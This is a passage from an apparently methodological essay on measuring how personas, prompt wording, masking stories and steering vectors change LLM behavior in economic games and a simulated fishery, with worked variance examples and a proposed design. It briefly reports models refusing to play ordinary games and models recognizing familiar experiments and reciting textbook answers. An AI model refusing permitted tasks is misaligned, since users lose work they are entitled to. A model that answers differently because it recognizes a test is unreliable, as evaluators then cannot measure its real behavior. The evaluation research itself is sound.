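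These rates measure what models can infer when asked, which may be more than they infer while choosing a catch. An earlier round with older models found a rate of 51% but covered only 39 papers, so the increase is partly uncertain.

The evidence is better that knowledge of the literature affects the choice itself. When Cook and colleagues asked for a rationale, Phi 4's reason for offering 40% was that people commonly accept offers of around 40–50%. That is true of the ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves the proposer with nothing, but in the game Phi 4 was playing, a rejection would have left it with the whole pot. It had apparently recalled the wrong experiment, so its seemingly generous offer may have been a cautious bid. Gemma 3 drew on the same literature and offered nothing, as theory recommends for a rational player. Recognition can therefore raise or lower a model's offer, and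 an evaluator can't simply subtract its effect.

Changing the multiplier can help to detect whether a model is reciting a familiar answer. In Long and Teplica's game, the multiplier is 1.6 and each point in the pot returns 0.8 points to the player who contributed it, so a selfish player should contribute nothing. With a multiplier of 2.4, each point would return 1.2, and a selfish player should contribute everything. A model with selfish instructions that still contributes nothing is either reciting the familiar answer or getting the arithmetic wrong. Asking it to calculate the payoff from one extra point would help to distinguish the two.

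### Hiding the game in another story

Evaluators can also keep a model from recognizing a game by masking it, which means telling a different story with the same payoffs. Cook and colleagues turned their dictator game into a currency trade. A trader holds a position worth $100,000 and may offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount of p. If the buyer accepts, the trader receives (1 − p) × $100,000. If not, the trader sells at the full market price. The discount corresponds to the gift, and the trader again does best with p = 0.

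Offers fell as the stories became more anonymous and less like dividing a sum of money. In the currency version, both Llama 4 models settled on zero. Cook and colleagues conclude from the models' reasoning that the mask worked at least partly because it led the models to rely less on what they knew about dictator games.

The new story did more than mask the original. Most people would see nothing unfair in refusing a discount to a financial institution, even if they would share a windfall with a stranger. The story also casts the decision maker as a trader, a role label with strong associations. The experiment was meant to remove a social cue, but it replaced that cue with a character whose traits the story never described.

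Two more versions would help separate these explanations. One would keep the textbook game but make the recipient a financial institution. The other would hide the game in a story where sharing still matters, such as a worker dividing a bonus with a colleague. If offers dropped only in the first, social distance would be the likelier cause. Cook and colleagues also note that they found their masks by substantial trial and error, and a story chosen because it makes models act selfishly can't show that selfishness is their real preference.

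A mask can also hide information that the agents need. In one experiment that *The PIMMUR Principles* repeats, agents choose their friends and enemies, and the outcome counts as balanced if, for example, two friends share an enemy. When the prompt listed the relations, 61% of the groups were balanced, compared with 34% when agents had to infer them from conversation. The authors attribute the drop largely to the models no longer recognizing the theory behind the experiment. But agents that don't know who is whose enemy will also find it harder to reach a balanced outcome, even if they recognize the theory.

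A model can easily recognize a game presented as bare rules, but a realistic setting lets it infer a character, as happened in *ANIMASK* even without the character cards. The best an evaluator can do is run both versions. If the persona has a similar effect in both, neither recognition nor the setting is likely to explain it. If the results differ, a company learns more from the realistic version closest to its planned use.

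Control vectors, also called steering directions, leave the story unchanged. Cook and colleagues built theirs from pairs of currency-trade prompts that called the model either "a rationally optimizing agent" or "a fair and equitable agent". They applied the difference to the model as it played the ordinary dictator game. Steering toward rational optimizing moved offers toward zero, and steering toward fairness moved them toward half. Even Gemma 3, which always offered nothing without a persona, offered something under extreme steering.

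Steering the model with the vector leaves the game's text unchanged, so it can't remove the goal or make the experiment easier to recognize from the wording. But the two phrases used to build the vector are themselves short personas, so, like the earlier generosity direction, it can't be used to find the model's default.

### Rewording one persona

Evaluators can write the same persona in several ways to check whether its effect comes from the persona itself or from the exact wording. The differences in results between versions also show how much wording alone matters, which gives a baseline for judging the persona's effect.

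Einwiller and colleagues similarly varied the task instructions, writing ten neutral versions by hand and running each ten times instead of running one version a hundred times. Some models, such as Claude 3 Haiku, stayed close to an even split throughout. Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more sensitive to wording, and gave away much more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin".

Removing a persona also changes the prompt's wording, so measuring its effect requires a comparison with rewordings that keep the meaning. *The PIMMUR Principles* makes this comparison in a simulation of fake news. The original prompt instructed agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. Deleting the instruction cut the share of agents who believed the story from 56% to 33%. The gap shrank from 23 points to 16 when both conditions were rerun with prompts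 rephrased by about as much as the deletion had changed them. The paper also tests an instruction to show the opposite bias. An equivalent test for John would use a greedy version, a generous version and one without either trait, each in several wordings.

Rewording a persona fails when the new version changes the character. "Puts his family first" is a poor substitute for "selfish", for example, because it describes someone many readers would admire. An evaluator could ask people who don't know the purpose of the experiment to read the versions and rate how much each character would take, then keep only the versions with similar ratings.

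The form of the answer can matter as much as the persona. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested four models in five decisions, including a public goods game. Having the models choose from a list of amounts instead of naming one significantly changed their answers in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision. Personas significantly changed answers in 100 of 280 comparisons, a lower share, although the difference could be due to chance. If an experiment let an agent named John type any number but gave an agent without a persona a list, their answers would probably differ even if the name had no effect.

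### Answers that never arrive

Some models refuse to play. Wang and colleagues quote earlier experiments in which models replied that, as AI language models, they couldn't take part in surveys or make decisions of their own. A prompt telling an agent that it is John gives it less reason to reply this way, so removing the persona may produce more refusals. If evaluators discard those refusals, the answers that remain are selected differently with and without the persona.

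Suppose an evaluator runs a model 100 times without a persona. It refuses 30 times and cooperates in 49 of the other 70 runs, or 70%. With a fisherman persona, it never refuses and cooperates in 65 of 100 runs. The persona seems to lower cooperation by 5 points, but the direction of the effect is unknown because it depends on what the model would have done in the 30 runs it refused. If it would have defected in all of them, the default rate would be 49% and the persona would raise cooperation by 16 points. If it would have cooperated in all of them, the default rate would be 79% and the persona would lower cooperation by 14 points.

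Evaluators commonly run the model until it has given 100 usable answers, as Wang and colleagues do, but this makes the sample larger without solving the problem. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the proportion of invalid answers, which only 4 of the 12 published studies they reviewed had done. In a simulated society, evaluators could also define what a refusal does. In a fishery, for example, an agent that names no catch could take no fish, and the evaluator could report these months separately from months of deliberate restraint.

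### Crossing personas with models

In a factorial design, evaluators test every model with every persona and with no persona. This measures the interaction between persona and model directly and shows whether a result depends on an unusual persona or an unusual model.

Wang and colleagues compared 14 personas with a baseline that had none. Occupations changed the models' decisions significantly in 48% of comparisons, and traits such as age, gender and ethnicity did so in 26%. This suggests that a fisherman persona can matter, though the occupational personas in the study described the work rather than just naming it. In the public goods game, the closest of the five decisions to GovSim, personas of all types had a significant effect in only 12.5% of comparisons. These percentages don't measure the size of the effects. Without a persona, GPT-4o gave exactly $50 in every dictator game, so even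 a small shift can be significant.

Evaluators need a no-persona baseline because different personas can shift a model's answers in the same direction. Wang and colleagues mention earlier evidence that male and female personas may do this. Evaluators who compared only those two would find little difference between them and might conclude that the persona didn't matter.

Cook and colleagues gave seven models 60 detailed personas and measured how much of the variation in dictator-game offers came from which persona the model had and where in the prompt it appeared. Together, these two factors accounted for 65% of the variation for Gemma 3 and 6% or less for each of the other models. These percentages can't rule out a shift common to all 60 personas, since that would add nothing to the differences between them. Moving the description between the system prompt and the user's message changed Gemma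 3's offer by about 19% of the pot.

Researchers disagree about whether to use personas, mainly because they ask different questions. Wang and colleagues advise leaving them out unless the research requires them. *The PIMMUR Principles* requires diverse profiles because it judges simulations of human groups, which are diverse. Under its principles, it is still steering to make most agents highly selfish and then draw general conclusions about public goods games. An evaluator studying the model itself needs to test it without a persona to find its default behavior, and with several personas to see how far it departs from that default.

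### A worked example of shared variation

Evaluators who use such designs often report the shares of variation attributed to the model, the persona and their interaction. These shares are easy to misread, as a small invented example shows.

| | Persona 1 | Persona 2 | Persona 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Average | 70% | 60% | 50% | 60% |

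The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between the six rates and their average of 60. Only two rates differ from 60, so the total is 20² + 20² = 800. The models have the same average, which makes the model's share zero. For the persona's share, take the distance of each column's average from 60, square it, and count it once for each model:

2 × (10² + 0² + 10²) = 400.

The remaining 400 is the interaction. In percentages, the model accounts for 0%, the persona for 50% and the interaction for 50%.

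The two models react very differently to personas. A's cooperation rate ranges over 40 points, while B's never changes. A reader might miss this and conclude that the choice of model doesn't matter and that personas have a substantial effect in general. The persona accounts for half of the variation because averaging spreads A's reaction over both models. If one model out of k reacts to personas and the rest never do, the persona's share is 1/k and the interaction's is (k − 1)/k. Adding eight more models like B would therefore reduce the persona's share from 50% to 10%, even though A's behavior would not change.

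Chance enlarges all of these figures. If a model truly cooperates at rate C, the rate observed in n independent runs has a variance of C(1 − C)/n. With ten runs in each of the six cells, chance would add about 1,130 to the total of 800 on average, and some of that would be counted as part of the model's share, which is truly zero. With 100 runs in each cell, chance would add about 113. An evaluator can estimate this contribution from the repeated runs and report it separately.

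More runs don't help with wording. If each persona has only one wording, the calculation credits the effect of that wording to the persona, or to the interaction if the models react to it differently. Let s be the typical difference between a single wording's true rate and the average over all suitable wordings. With W wordings and R runs of each, the variance of a cell's average is approximately

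s²/W + C(1 − C)/(W × R).

Suppose s is 10 points and C is 60%. A thousand runs of one wording give a typical error of about 10 points, almost all of it from the wording. Running ten wordings ten times each reduces the error to about 6 points with a tenth as many runs in total.

### A minimum design and report

An evaluator who wants to learn about a model from its behavior in a fishery could run a small but adequate experiment starting from one frozen month on the lake. All versions would use the same rules, neighbors and history, written without reference to any agent's character. They would also state the stakes in the same words, such as "You decide the catch for one of five fishing licenses. Each ton earns the license $1,000." A human, an AI and an agent of unstated identity would then have the same task. Only the following line would differ.

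| Condition | Added line | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | none | the default, C(m, 0) |
| AI identity | "You are an AI agent." | whether the default already behaves like a declared AI |
| Role label | "You are a fisherman." | the effect of the occupation |
| Restrained character | "You are a fisherman who worries about the stock." | the effect of a trait that favors cooperation |
| Greedy character | "You are a fisherman who wants the biggest catch." | the effect of a trait that opposes it |

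Each condition would need at least five wordings. The shared instructions would also need five versions, so that the condition without a persona varies too. Running each wording 20 times gives 100 decisions per condition, or 1,000 across five conditions and two models. When rates are near 50%, the difference between two conditions has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so detecting smaller effects takes more runs. If the company already has a deployment prompt, it belongs in the experiment as a sixth condition. How much weight each result deserves depends on which of the four meanings of the model's own disposition the evaluator is using.

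One frozen month can't show how agents influence one another over a year. The evaluator could add full runs, changing one agent's persona in some and all five in others, to see how much of the personas' effect comes through the neighbors.

The report should print every prompt in full, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any text the software adds between turns. It should also give the exact model version and settings, the number of refusals in each condition, and how often the model could identify the experiment when asked in a separate conversation. Above all, it should publish the cooperation rate for each model, persona and wording, with the number of runs behind it. In the worked example, readers need the six rates to see that model B ignored its personas, because the percentages of variation don't show it.
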